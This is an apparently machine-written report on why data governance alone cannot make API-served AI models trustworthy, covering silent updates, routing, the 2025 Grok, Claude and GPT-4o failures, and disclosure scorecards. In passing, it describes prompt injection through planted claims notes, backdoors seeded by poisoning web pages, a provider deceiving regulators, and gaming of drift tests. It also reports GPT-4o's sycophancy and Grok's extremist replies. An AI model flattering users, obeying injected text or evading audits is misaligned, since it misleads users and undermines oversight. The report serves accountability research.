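# Outside checks on AI models sold as closed services, and why data governance alone falls short

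## Models behind an API and what data governance covers

A large language model is a program that writes text piece by piece. Its behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers that a company sets by training the model on a very large collection of text. Most people who use the strongest models don't have a copy of one and instead reach it through an API, an interface through which a customer's software sends requests to a model running on someone else's computers. A closed model is one whose weights the company keeps to itself. The best-known examples are OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. The provider is the company that develops the model and sells the service, and the customer is the business or public body that builds on it. Some customers go through a host, a company that serves models developed by others.

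A customer who uses a model through an API cannot inspect the model itself. One response is data governance, meaning an organisation's rules and records for where data comes from, how good it is, who may use it and for what. Others argue that rules about data, whoever writes them, cannot make such a model trustworthy, and that people outside the company selling it need their own ways to check and constrain it. The disagreement centres on what the model does between receiving a question and returning an answer.

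### One request, there and back

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) follows a single request at an Indian insurer. A claims officer asks the company's assistant whether a household policy covers water damage from a burst geyser (a water heater, in Indian English) and what the status of claim 4471 is. Before the question reaches any large model, software converts it into a list of numbers that encodes its meaning, searches the policy documents and claims notes for passages with similar numbers, and ranks the results. This process, called retrieval, can determine the answer on its own, because even a very good model may answer the geyser question wrongly if the search misses the exclusion clause.

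The application then joins the passages, the question, the earlier conversation and the insurer's instructions into one long text. The model has no separate channel for commands, so a sentence that somebody has planted in a claims note can work as an instruction, and the officer would never see it.

The insurer cannot see what happens to its text after sending it to the provider. The provider may add a system prompt, standing instructions that the model reads before the customer's text. *Refusals and fallback*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, describes safety filters called classifiers, automated systems that can decline requests in areas such as cyberattacks or biology. The customer then receives an ordinary successful response marked as a refusal, in most cases with a category. Anthropic warns that harmless work can also trigger some of these filters. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI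 added classifiers that monitor the model while it writes and can stop an answer partway through.

The request may also go to a different model from the one the user picked. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, a router chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model based on the conversation's type and difficulty, the tools it needed and what the user had asked for. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company kept training the router on signals such as users switching models, and smaller versions of the models took over once a user hit a usage limit. A month later, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reposted by the blogger Willison (2025) that OpenAI was testing a system that might send individual messages to another model when a chat turned to sensitive or emotional subjects. He said ChatGPT would name the active model if asked.

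Anthropic does something similar with biology. When a classifier flags a request to Claude Fable 5, the request goes to Opus 5, which is less capable in that field. The switch is automatic in Anthropic's own apps but off for API customers until they configure it, so the same named model can behave differently in the apps and through the API. Customers who choose the default setting let Anthropic pick the replacement. Anthropic does not publish that routing for each model. Each response does name the model that produced it, which is useful, but Anthropic's own servers supply the name and customers have nothing to check it against.

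Hardware can also change a model's output. Computers round numbers as they add them, so (a + b) + c and a + (b + c) can differ in the last digits. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) explains that different chips split long sums in different ways and therefore round differently. The same weights and input can thus produce slightly different numbers on two machines. This usually goes unnoticed, but a model chooses each next word by comparing probabilities, and when two candidates are almost tied, a tiny difference can change the choice and the text that follows.

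*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts the things a provider can change after release into layers. The model layer covers the weights, including quantisation, which stores them at lower precision to make the model cheaper to run. The system layer covers system prompts, classifiers, retrieval, tools, routing and the amount of computation used for each answer. The surface layer covers differences between a chatbot and the API to the same model. Abraham and Bucknall argue that current governance frameworks mostly address the model layer, while many changes happen in the system layer, where outsiders cannot inspect the prompts or classifiers.

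The insurer receives the model's answer, and the officer reads it and writes "not covered" on the file. The answer, which no person wrote, is now a record that someone's claim depends on.

### What data governance controls

The Data Management Association, a professional body, treats data governance as authority and control over the management of data assets. In practice, an organisation must be able to account for any record's origin, consent, quality, access and retention, which are the core of the discipline. For claim 4471, the insurer should know where the file came from, whether it has the policyholder's consent or another legal basis for using it, whether the entries are accurate, which officers may open it, and when to delete it. Failures in these areas are expensive. Darapaneni and colleagues cite the £20 million fine that Britain's data protection regulator imposed on British Airways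 in 2020, after a breach affecting about 429,612 customers. The regulator's complaints included weak security, poor monitoring of data flows and the collection of more data than the airline needed.

These questions all assume a fixed object, such as a record with an owner, a location and a deletion date. A model's answer is new text that source documents influence, and it may be different next time. Darapaneni and colleagues respond by widening the definition of data governance to include whatever computational systems infer, generate, remember and act upon. Under that definition, governing the data is close to governing the model, and the dispute over whether data governance is enough becomes partly a dispute over what the term means. The argument below uses the narrower and more common sense, in which data governance means governing the data itself.

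### Whose data, and whose rules

"Internal data governance" has two meanings in discussions of rented models, and people can easily mistake a true reassurance about one for a reassurance about the other.

A provider that says "data governance" may mean control of its training data: what it collected, under what licence, what it removed and how it checked the rest. Even if that control is excellent, outsiders can rarely tell. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of public disclosure, 20 of which concern how a company acquired and processed its training data and what the data contains. The average total was about 41, down from 58 the year before, and training data was among the most opaque topics. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported results on, so readers can't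 tell whether a high test score reflects ability or memorised test material. The index measures only what companies publish, so a low score shows that outsiders have little information but isn't evidence that a company handled its data carelessly. IBM scored 95, which suggests that other companies could disclose much more than they do.

For a customer, data governance means control of its own data. The insurer can clean its claims files, restrict who sees them, remove names before sending a request and keep a log of what it sent. Darapaneni and colleagues describe the limits of that control for a customer of GPT, Claude or Gemini. The customer controls the prompt, the material it supplies with the prompt and any safeguards it puts around the call, but not the weights, the training data, the updates to the model or what the provider logs. It can get contractual promises that the provider will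 not train on its data and will delete it after a set time, but these cover only the handling of that data and do not change the model.

So the insurer could pass every inspection of its own records and still know nothing about what the model learned or which instructions the provider gave it that day. Ansari (2026) notes in *Beyond Training* that the company that trains a model is often not the one that serves it to users, and that a fourth party may have retrained the model or built the software around it. Ansari also finds that the computing-power thresholds in EU, US and UK policy apply to training and do not cover what happens when a model answers requests.

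### Closed, open-weight and fully open models

Language models need not be this secret, and Donaghy and colleagues distinguish several degrees of openness. At the closed end, users get access through an API and learn neither the model's design nor how the company arrived at it. With an open-weight model, such as Qwen or DeepSeek, anyone may download the weights. Users can run the model on their own machines, study its internals and keep one version for as long as they like, so they don't have to worry about routing or unannounced changes. They must also secure the model themselves, and they can strip out its safety training.

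Released weights do not reveal the training data. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), open-weight developers as a group scored higher than closed ones, but DeepSeek scored 32 points and Alibaba, the developer of Qwen, scored 26, both below the average. A customer that rents an open-weight model from a host also uses it through an API. The customer could compare the host's answers with those of its own copy, but it cannot see what the host is running.

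Open-source models, in Donaghy and colleagues' use of the term, also include the data and the recipe, as OLMo and Pythia do. This settles nearly every question about a model's origin. But because of the rounding problem, someone who repeats the recipe on other hardware gets slightly different weights, and cannot tell whether the difference comes from harmless rounding or a small amount of undisclosed data. This matters because a few data points can be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off.

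Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn built OPEN-1B to try to close this gap. They forced every calculation into one fixed order, which is somewhat slower but makes different kinds of chip give results that are identical to the last bit. They then published the full pretraining data, the code, a saved copy of the model for every 100 steps of training, and a tool that replays any single step on an ordinary computer. No one person could replay the whole run, so the plan relies on many volunteers to check a part each. The model has 1.61 billion weights, which is small by commercial standards. A perfect replay would establish that the declared data and recipe produced these weights, but not that the model behaves well or that a company offering it through an API is really serving it.

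### Kinds of access, and what a checker does with them

What an outsider can learn about a closed model depends on what the provider lets them see. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) takes the first three terms below from software testing and adds a fourth, "outside-the-box" access, which this report calls access to records.

| Kind of access | What the outsider gets | What this makes possible |
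|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Sends inputs and reads outputs, nothing more | Test questions; attempts to provoke bad answers |
| Grey-box | Black-box access plus some internal signals, such as the probability of each word | Attacks guided by those signals |
| White-box | The weights and the model's internal activity | Stronger attacks; study of internal mechanisms; retraining to bring out dormant abilities |
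| Access to records | Documents, training data, logs, code, staff | Tracing a fault to data or method; reviewing the company's own tests |

Access to records is different in kind from white-box access. Having the weights does not let someone simply read off which documents the model was trained on, and a person can have all the documents without ever having queried the model. Definitions of white-box access differ on whether it includes the training data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, a 2024 paper on evidence in auditing, notes that it typically does not, whereas Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) include the data in their definition in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Readers therefore need to ask whether a claim of "full access" covers the training data.

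*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) treats time as a separate item, alongside access to the model and information about it. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to examine Claude Sonnet 4.5. Companies limit access because of trade secrets and privacy, according to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026). A provider can also use its control over access to mislead regulators. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) describes a provider that removed only the material a regulator's searches would bring up.

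There are also several names for what an outsider does with its access. For Brundage and colleagues, an evaluation measures some property of a system or a company, such as how often the insurer's assistant misreads an exclusion clause. Verification confirms whether a claim is true, such as a provider's statement that it does not train on customers' prompts. An audit is a larger undertaking, so a provider can publish dozens of evaluations without having been audited. In an audit, a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technology and claims to assure others that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. In a third-party audit, that party is independent of the company.

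Certification goes a step further by stating publicly that a product met a particular standard. The UL mark, which shows that a product has met safety standards, appears on some 22 billion products a year. In the EU, manufacturers can vouch for many products themselves, but an accredited outside body must review and test the design of high-risk ones. Unlike a kettle, a served model may change after it is certified, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate finding about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks.

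### The argument in steps

Several writers give reasons not to rely on data governance alone. Darapaneni and colleagues describe an AI system as a cycle, D<sub>t</sub> → AI<sub>t</sub> → A<sub>t</sub> → D<sub>t+1</sub>, in which data feeds the system's processing, the processing leads to an action, and the action creates new data. Governing only D<sub>t</sub> leaves the processing and the action ungoverned. Brundage and colleagues add that outsiders are right to distrust companies that assess their own work. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that developers lack the independence, and often the expertise, to manage the risks of their products alone, though it also cites scholars who think that nobody else has the resources.

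1. The answer a customer receives depends on weights, system prompts, safety filters, retrieval, routing and hardware as well as on data.
2. The provider's data governance covers its training data, and outsiders cannot inspect how well it works.
3. The customer's data governance covers the data that the customer holds and sends, and does not reach the rented model.
4. Even together, then, the two leave parts of the system ungoverned that can change its behaviour, and the provider can alter those parts without telling anyone.
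5. Trust in a system that affects other people should not rest only on the word of the company that sells it.
6. Outsiders therefore need ways to check the system that do not depend on the provider's word, and some power to constrain it when a check fails.

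## The Grok and Claude failures of 2025 and the limits of data governance

The argument depends heavily on its fourth step, the factual claim that parts of a served model lie outside anyone's data governance and can change how the model behaves. Failures at xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025 offer a way to test this claim. All three companies published detailed explanations of what had gone wrong, but outsiders have little independent evidence about the internal causes.

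### Three changes to Grok's instructions

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Users of X, the social network Musk also owns, can tag @grok in a post and get a public reply. In February 2025, some of them noticed a new line in Grok's system prompt telling it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". In *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, Nolan (2025) reported that xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had added the line without asking anyone. xAI removed it after users pointed it out, and Nolan calls the episode brief. Babuschkin said the system was working as it should, and he had a point, since users caught the change only because xAI let them read its prompts.

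In May somebody changed Grok's prompt again. According to an xAI statement in Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI Says 'Unauthorized Modification' Made Grok Spout White Genocide*, the change was made at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May and directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Grok began to bring up the conspiracy theory of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to people who had asked about something else. One user who asked about a picture of a dog got a long answer about killings of white farmers. According to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), New York Times reporter Aric Toler documented the pattern the same day, and two other outlets confirmed it.

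Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that Grok's replies went on for several hours. xAI gave an explanation on Thursday night, more than a day and a half after the change. It admitted that somebody had bypassed its code review for prompt changes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025). It also promised to publish its prompts and monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

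The July failure was worse. At about 11 p.m. on 7 July, xAI updated software that runs before the bot, which attached an old, discarded set of instructions to Grok's prompt. Grok then posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler, and at one point called itself "MechaHitler". xAI's staff saw the replies the next morning and ran experiments to find the instructions responsible. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces the three lines they blamed. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The others instructed it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to reply like a human and be engaging. In a thread that already contained extremist posts, these lines led Grok to produce more extremist content. xAI switched the bot off on the afternoon of 8 July, 16 hours after the update.

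No inspection of xAI's training data would have caught any of these changes, because all of them were made after training. The July case is the clearest example. In its full statement, reposted on a Dutch web page titled *Groks instructies*, xAI called the cause "independent of the underlying language model" and said the problem had affected no other service running on its Grok models. If that is right, models that behaved normally in xAI's other products praised Hitler on X because of a few lines of text. xAI also said it normally tests the whole system, including the prompt, before releasing changes, but it did not explain why those tests had missed this one.

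The training data also contributed. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, says in NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) that companies initially train such models on unfiltered online text, and that the changes to Grok seemed to have encouraged it to reproduce toxic material. Musk posted on 12 July that he had spent hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but that "there is too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level" (Maginative, *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*, 2025). This is compatible with xAI's statement, since the update explains why the replies started on the night of 7 July, and the training data helps to explain why the model could write them so readily. Cleaner data might have made the episode milder, but Grok was also imitating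 posts in the threads it was answering, which filtering the training data would not have removed.

Published prompts helped outsiders in February, but later events showed how little they guarantee. By April, The Decoder reported, Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation, although xAI said that the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspected retraining or some adjustment to the model's output. A change in the posts and web pages that Grok was reading might also have been the cause, and nobody outside could tell. In July, the blogger Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the line about political correctness did not appear in xAI's published prompt history, which xAI was updating by hand. Someone who had read every published prompt would therefore have missed the instruction that xAI later blamed.

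### Three bugs in the systems that run Claude

The Grok failures involved instructions that a person could read. Claude's problems in August and September 2025 were harder to see, and nobody had meant to change its behaviour. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces several weeks of worse answers to three overlapping bugs in the infrastructure that serves the model.

The longest-lasting bug began on 5 August and sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer inputs, which made the answers worse. It affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests until 29 August, when a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers misrouted many more. The share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. The routing was "sticky", so a user who had reached a wrong server once was likely to keep reaching it. About 30% of the people who used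 Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September and finished rolling it out on its own services by 16 September.

Another bug began on 25 August, when Anthropic introduced a faulty setting on some servers. It occasionally gave a high probability to words or characters that did not belong in the answer. A few people who asked a question in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of the reply, and some code contained obvious errors. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

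The remaining bug was related to the rounding problem that Donaghy and colleagues describe. Claude is too large for one chip, so the software that picks each next word has to compare the candidates' probabilities across many chips. The model's probabilities were 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, the program that translates Anthropic's code for Google's chips, converted some of the calculations to 32-bit to save time. Different parts of the calculation could then identify different candidates as the most likely, and sometimes the software dropped the true one. Anthropic had noticed a version of this in December 2024 and added a workaround. In late August 2025 it rewrote the code, believed it had fixed the cause, and removed the workaround. But the workaround had also been hiding a deeper fault in a shortcut for finding the most probable candidates. The shortcut sometimes returned completely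 wrong results, so the same question could work on one attempt and fail on the next.

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish these complaints from the usual ones, and it opened an investigation only in late August. Its own evaluations had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Anthropic's privacy rules restrict engineers' access to conversations, especially ones that users have not reported, but engineers needed to see the bad answers to reproduce the bugs. These rules are a kind of data governance most customers would want, and they protected customers' data, but they also made it harder to find out why customers were getting bad answers.

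*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites this episode as one reason outsiders should be able to detect such changes with ordinary queries. It says the bugs went undetected for weeks despite affecting 16% of Sonnet 4 requests at peak. That is accurate, but for most of those weeks the share was nearer 1%.

Checking Claude's training data could not have revealed any of the three bugs. Customers were renting the same model, with the same training, but the quality they got depended on where they rented it. The misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. The other two bugs did not affect either service.

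### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up button

OpenAI's failure in April 2025 is less clear-cut, because data was part of the cause. On 24 and 25 April the company rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives OpenAI's early assessment of why this happened.

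After a model's initial training, OpenAI has it write answers, scores them with several reward signals, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The qualities scored include correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so the new signal probably favoured agreement. OpenAI also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

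OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and went ahead. It did not announce the update, which it expected to be subtle. By Sunday 27 April, after two days of watching early use and feedback, the company saw that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. The rollout and rollback lasted around five days in total.

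An ordinary review would probably have approved the thumbs-up data. The data came from OpenAI's own users, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that it was inaccurate or that the wrong people had access to it. But data governance also covers what an organisation may use data for, and a reviewer who took that seriously might have asked whether a thumbs-up measures a good answer or a pleasing one. That question would have been useful but not sufficient, because the failure also depended on how much weight the signal carried against the others, and OpenAI could only see the combined effect by testing the finished model. I think good data governance could have made this failure less likely but could not have ruled it out.

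### The case for governing data

These failures are a poor test of what defenders of data governance want it for, even though they make it look weak. *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models* (Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur, 2024) makes the best case for it. The paper focuses less on orderly company records than on using data to control what the most capable models can do. Its definition of data governance covers policies and mechanisms that monitor, regulate and control data throughout the development of an AI system.

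Hausenloy and colleagues argue mainly that data controls can act earlier than other checks. Tests of a finished model can find a dangerous ability only after the model has acquired it. Limits on computing power restrict how much training a developer can do, but not what the model learns from it. Developers can remove dangerous material from the training data, such as specialised material that would help someone design a biological weapon, before the model learns anything. Data may also be a useful bottleneck. Developers need roughly proportionally more of it as they use more computing power, and Hausenloy and colleagues cite estimates that suitable public data could run out between 2026 and 2032. A government that controlled access to good data could therefore slow the growth of models it thought society was not ready for.

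They recommend five measures:

- People who produce dangerous data would plant "canary tokens" in it, unique strings that could later reveal whether a developer had used the data without permission.
- Developers would have to filter harmful material out of their training sets.
- Above some threshold, developers and data vendors would have to disclose their datasets to a third-party evaluator.
- Both would have to protect their datasets, and their methods for generating artificial data, against theft.
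- Vendors would have to verify who was buying certain datasets and tell the government.

Some harms begin in data, and for those data governance has advantages over testing answers. Attackers can extract information from a trained model, which may include personal details it memorised. A provider can filter these details out of the answers, but they remain in the model, and someone may get past the filter. Copyright disputes depend on what a developer copied, which a sample of answers can suggest but rarely prove, and EU law already places some duties on developers here. Poisoning may be the strongest example. Hausenloy and colleagues point out that an attacker can alter public web pages that developers commonly collect, at low cost and without much expertise. If this creates a backdoor that only one odd phrase triggers, an outside tester could send thousands of questions without finding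 it. Someone who could examine the training data would have a chance of finding it, though Hausenloy and colleagues cite research in which attackers got past even certified defences against poisoning.

Data can also cause trouble after training. A week after the July incident, xAI reported a separate fault in its new model, Grok 4, in a note that Willison (2025) reposted. The model had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the web and found a viral meme in which Grok called itself "MechaHitler". A check on the training data would have missed this too, but it was still a failure of data, because the model relied on bad search results. Hausenloy and colleagues include retrieval in their account of the data supply chain, and Darapaneni and colleagues treat retrieved information as one of seven states that governance has to cover. Under definitions this broad, data governance could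 have helped here.

Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that data governance has weaknesses. Data is easy to copy and hard to withdraw once it is online, and a developer can store or move it with far less equipment than a data centre needs. A developer can also generate artificial data privately, bypassing the supply chain that a regulator is watching. Filtering has drawbacks too, since a model may need to have seen racist text to recognise and counter it. They accept that some abilities and behaviours may not trace back to particular training examples, and that filtering harmful content cannot by itself guarantee a well-behaved model. They present data governance as a complement to testing and to limits on computing power.

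The paper's proposal also calls for outside checks. Its reporting rule sends datasets to an outside evaluator, and its rule for vendors sends information to the government. The paper therefore doesn't support trusting companies' internal controls or treating a provider's own data governance as enough.

### Two claims that need different evidence

Critics of data governance tend to conflate two claims, that controlling the data does not determine how a served model behaves and that outsiders cannot verify the controls a provider says it has. Either could be true without the other. Outsiders can check the training data of the fully open OPEN-1B, yet a company serving that model could still give it a bad instruction. Conversely, all of a model's faults could come from its data, but outsiders could not check that data if the company kept it private.

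The claim about behaviour needs support from cases in which the answers changed while the training data stayed the same. Grok in July and Claude in August are good examples, if the companies' explanations are right. They show that such failures happen, but not how common they are compared with failures that begin in data. Users notice when a chatbot suddenly starts praising Hitler. If a slant in the training data had been there since the model's release, they would have no earlier version to compare it with and might never complain. A list of famous incidents will therefore overrepresent failures caused by sudden changes to prompts and servers, relative to those caused by data.

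The incidents are much weaker evidence for the claim about verifying training data, because none of them depended on a false statement about that data. The low level of disclosure that Wan and colleagues found is better evidence. Musk's plans for Grok show why disclosure matters. In June 2025, according to Axios' *Elon Musk wants to put his thumb on the AI scale* (2025), he proposed to have a new version of Grok rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge", adding what was missing and deleting errors, and then to retrain on the result. A company that did this would have very tight control of its training data. But whether anyone else should trust the model would depend on what the company had counted as an error, and outsiders would need to see the data to find out.

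The remedies differ as well. The worry that behaviour depends on more than data calls for ongoing testing of the system that customers actually use. If nobody can confirm what a provider says about its data, someone independent needs access to its records and the skill to interpret them, which is scarcer in some places than in others. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026), a report on openly shared AI for development, recommends investment in local evaluation and audit capabilities as a prerequisite for adopting such systems.

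In 2025, some Claude users suspected that its answers were getting worse, and Anthropic confirmed that they were. The company blamed the bugs alone and said it never lowers the quality of its models because of demand, time of day or server load. Careful testing by customers might have confirmed the decline weeks earlier, but it would not have shown what caused the decline or whether it was deliberate, so customers had to take Anthropic's word on both.

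## The Silent Updates Scorecard and what providers disclose

With most major releases, providers publish a system card or model card, which reports how the model did on safety tests, such as how often it refused dangerous requests. The insurer might read one before signing a contract, but the results help only if the insurer is using the same model the provider tested.

Abraham and Bucknall examined whether an outsider can check that the model behind an API is the one described in its safety report. They call an unbroken link between the two a "chain of custody", a term from the handling of criminal evidence. A silent update breaks that link. They define a silent update as a change that materially affects how a system behaves, made without a public disclosure that ties the change to a named version and a date.

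### How the scorecard works

The Silent Updates Scorecard covers nine providers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) and seven hosts, including Amazon's Bedrock and Microsoft's Azure OpenAI. It scores each provider on 29 questions about version names, changelogs (public lists of changes), differences between the chatbot and the API, the retirement of old models, the link between safety tests and versions, and how easily outsiders can reproduce answers or monitor a model. Many answers earn one point or none, but numerical ones, such as the days of notice before a model's retirement, can earn up to three. The maximum is 37 points, or 35 for Cohere and AI21, which have no comparable chatbot.

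One person did all the scoring, using public documents, terms of service and ordinary API access. The evidence file has more than 270 entries, each with a link, a date and the exact passage. A co-author later audited this evidence but did not score the providers independently, so nobody knows how often two raters would have disagreed. Two people independently scored every item in Wan and colleagues' transparency index, and they disagreed on about one in ten. A similar rate here would affect about three questions per provider, so small gaps in the ranking mean little. The zeros shared by all nine providers are more reliable, because Abraham and Bucknall searched for counterexamples in documentation, archived pages and the appendices of system cards.

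The average provider scored 16.4 points, or 44.4% of the maximum. OpenAI came first with 23 and Meta last with 8, though Meta's API was in preview or behind a waiting list for part of the study, which limited what the rater could check.

Some of the results depend on the difference between snapshots and aliases. A snapshot is one fixed version of a model with its own identifier. An alias is a stable name that the provider can point to different snapshots over time.

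| What the rater looked for | Providers that had it |
|---|---|
| Dated or otherwise versioned identifiers in the API | 9 of 9 |
| Published numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
| A documented way to stay on one snapshot | 5 of 9 |
| A public map from each alias to its current snapshot | 2 of 9 |
| A safety report that names the exact snapshot tested | 1 of 9, in part |
| A checkable link from an API answer back to an evaluation | 0 of 9 |
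| A usage policy for a specific model version | 0 of 9 |

### One name, ten releases

DeepSeek's alias "deepseek-chat" has been available continuously since May 2024. Over nineteen months, the company's release notes list ten releases under that name. At one point DeepSeek upgraded the model behind both "deepseek-chat" and "deepseek-coder" to DeepSeek V2.5, keeping both names so that customers' software would continue to work. If the insurer had tested "deepseek-chat" on a hundred old claims in May 2024, the results would have applied to a model it was no longer using a year later, even if it hadn't changed its own code.

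DeepSeek announced the ten releases, so they were not silent by Abraham and Bucknall's own definition, and the example is less damning than it may look. It does show that a model can change while its name stays the same, which Google and Anthropic also acknowledge in their documentation. It does not show how often providers change a model without announcing it. No study of public documents could measure that, because a truly silent update leaves no trace in them. Finding one takes repeated queries to the model itself.

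### Where the chain breaks

Eight of the nine providers keep a changelog, but most entries cover new models and prices. Only three or four providers describe changes in the behaviour of an existing model (Abraham and Bucknall give both figures), and two identify changes that affect safety. Chatbots are even harder to track because none of the seven providers that run one alongside their API discloses which dated snapshot the chatbot uses. A regulator who saw ChatGPT give a dangerous answer therefore could not infer that a business using the API would get the same one.

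Safety reports have a similar gap. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 gives detailed scores for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", but it does not specify which of the API's dated snapshots, such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", produced those scores.

Anthropic comes closest to closing the gap. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.7, it says it ran its evaluations on the final released snapshot, which has a fixed identifier. But some of the figures for dangerous abilities are the highest across several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards. This is a sensible way to estimate the worst case, but those figures don't describe the model customers use.

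Abraham and Bucknall still give Anthropic no credit for a checkable link between an answer and an evaluation. A customer could match the identifier in an API response to the one in the system card, but would still have to trust Anthropic about which model is running. The zero for all nine providers therefore covers two problems, one much harder than the other. Most providers could name the tested snapshot in their next system card with almost no effort, but proving that they are serving that snapshot would take technical tools that none of them now offers to the public.

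A model's availability, content filters and technical disclosures can also vary by host. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API in April 2026, while Amazon's Bedrock listed it until September. Azure by default applies content filters that OpenAI's own API does not have. Together AI discloses that it serves OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in a compressed number format, while Groq serves the same weights without disclosing the precision.

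The host Replicate identifies each deployment by a content hash, a short code computed from the deployed files that changes whenever the files do. Abraham and Bucknall take this as proof that a commercial service can use fixed identifiers. It is good evidence of that, but a customer who cannot obtain the files and compute the hash must still trust Replicate to run the files that the hash identifies.

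### Three triggers for disclosure

Existing rules often require a provider to act after a "material" or "substantial" change without specifying how large a change that is. Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers instead, each with its own duty:

- **Capability:** the provider would have to evaluate the model again in full if a change moved its test scores past a set threshold, significantly altered what it refuses, or gave it a new dangerous ability.
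- **Drift:** the provider would have to update its documentation if answers to a large, fixed set of prompts shifted by more than a set amount.
- **Component:** the provider would have to log and disclose, within a fixed period, any change to parts such as the system prompt, safety classifiers, retrieval, routing or tools.

The failures of 2025 give a rough idea of how these triggers would work. The component trigger fits Grok's July failure well, because xAI would have had to disclose the instructions missing from its published prompt history. That disclosure might have come only after the 16 hours were over, though. GPT-4o's flattery involved no new dangerous ability, so catching it would have depended on the drift trigger and on whether the fixed prompts happened to invite flattery. Claude's bugs are the hardest case. Anthropic might have logged the routine traffic change of 29 August,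 but it would have looked harmless, and the compiler fault does not fit any item on the component list.

Abraham and Bucknall expect providers to object to the cost, the greater exposure to audits and the loss of flexibility. They reply that aviation, pharmaceuticals and medical devices already have formal rules for disclosing and re-evaluating changes. They also concede that a provider could tune its model to do well on the reference prompts while its behaviour drifted on others. Rotating the prompts or keeping some secret would reduce this problem but not remove it. Their numerical thresholds are illustrations, and choosing real ones would mean deciding which behaviours matter most.

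### Training data in the Transparency Index

None of the scorecard's 29 questions is about training data. The best source on training data disclosure is the latest Foundation Model Transparency Index, published in December 2025. In it, Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on their main models as of May that year. On average, the companies earned 31% of the points for disclosing how they acquired their data and 15% for disclosing its properties, such as its size and mix of languages. Eight companies earned nothing for data properties. Only IBM named the sources of its licensed data, although the press has widely reported licensing deals in the industry.

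The table combines these results with the scorecard. Its last column covers terms of service, discussed below.

| Provider | Scorecard points | Index: data acquisition | Index: data properties | Terms restrict benchmarking or competing use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 23 of 37 | 8% | 0% | Yes |
| Cohere | 22 of 35 | Not scored | Not scored | Yes |
| Anthropic | 20 of 37 | 25% | 0% | Yes |
| Google | 18 of 37 | 33% | 0% | Yes |
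| xAI | 15 of 37 | 0% | 0% | Yes |
| Mistral | 15 of 37 | 0% | 0% | Yes |
| DeepSeek | 15 of 37 | 17% | 20% | No |
| AI21 | 12 of 35 | 92% | 0% | No |
| Meta | 8 of 37 | 33% | 20% | No |

OpenAI has the most points on the scorecard but discloses almost nothing about its training data. Meta, in last place, discloses more. AI21 explains in detail how it acquired its data but doesn't disclose the data's size or composition. Openness about one subject is a poor guide to openness about another, so customers who want an "open" provider have to decide what they need to know.

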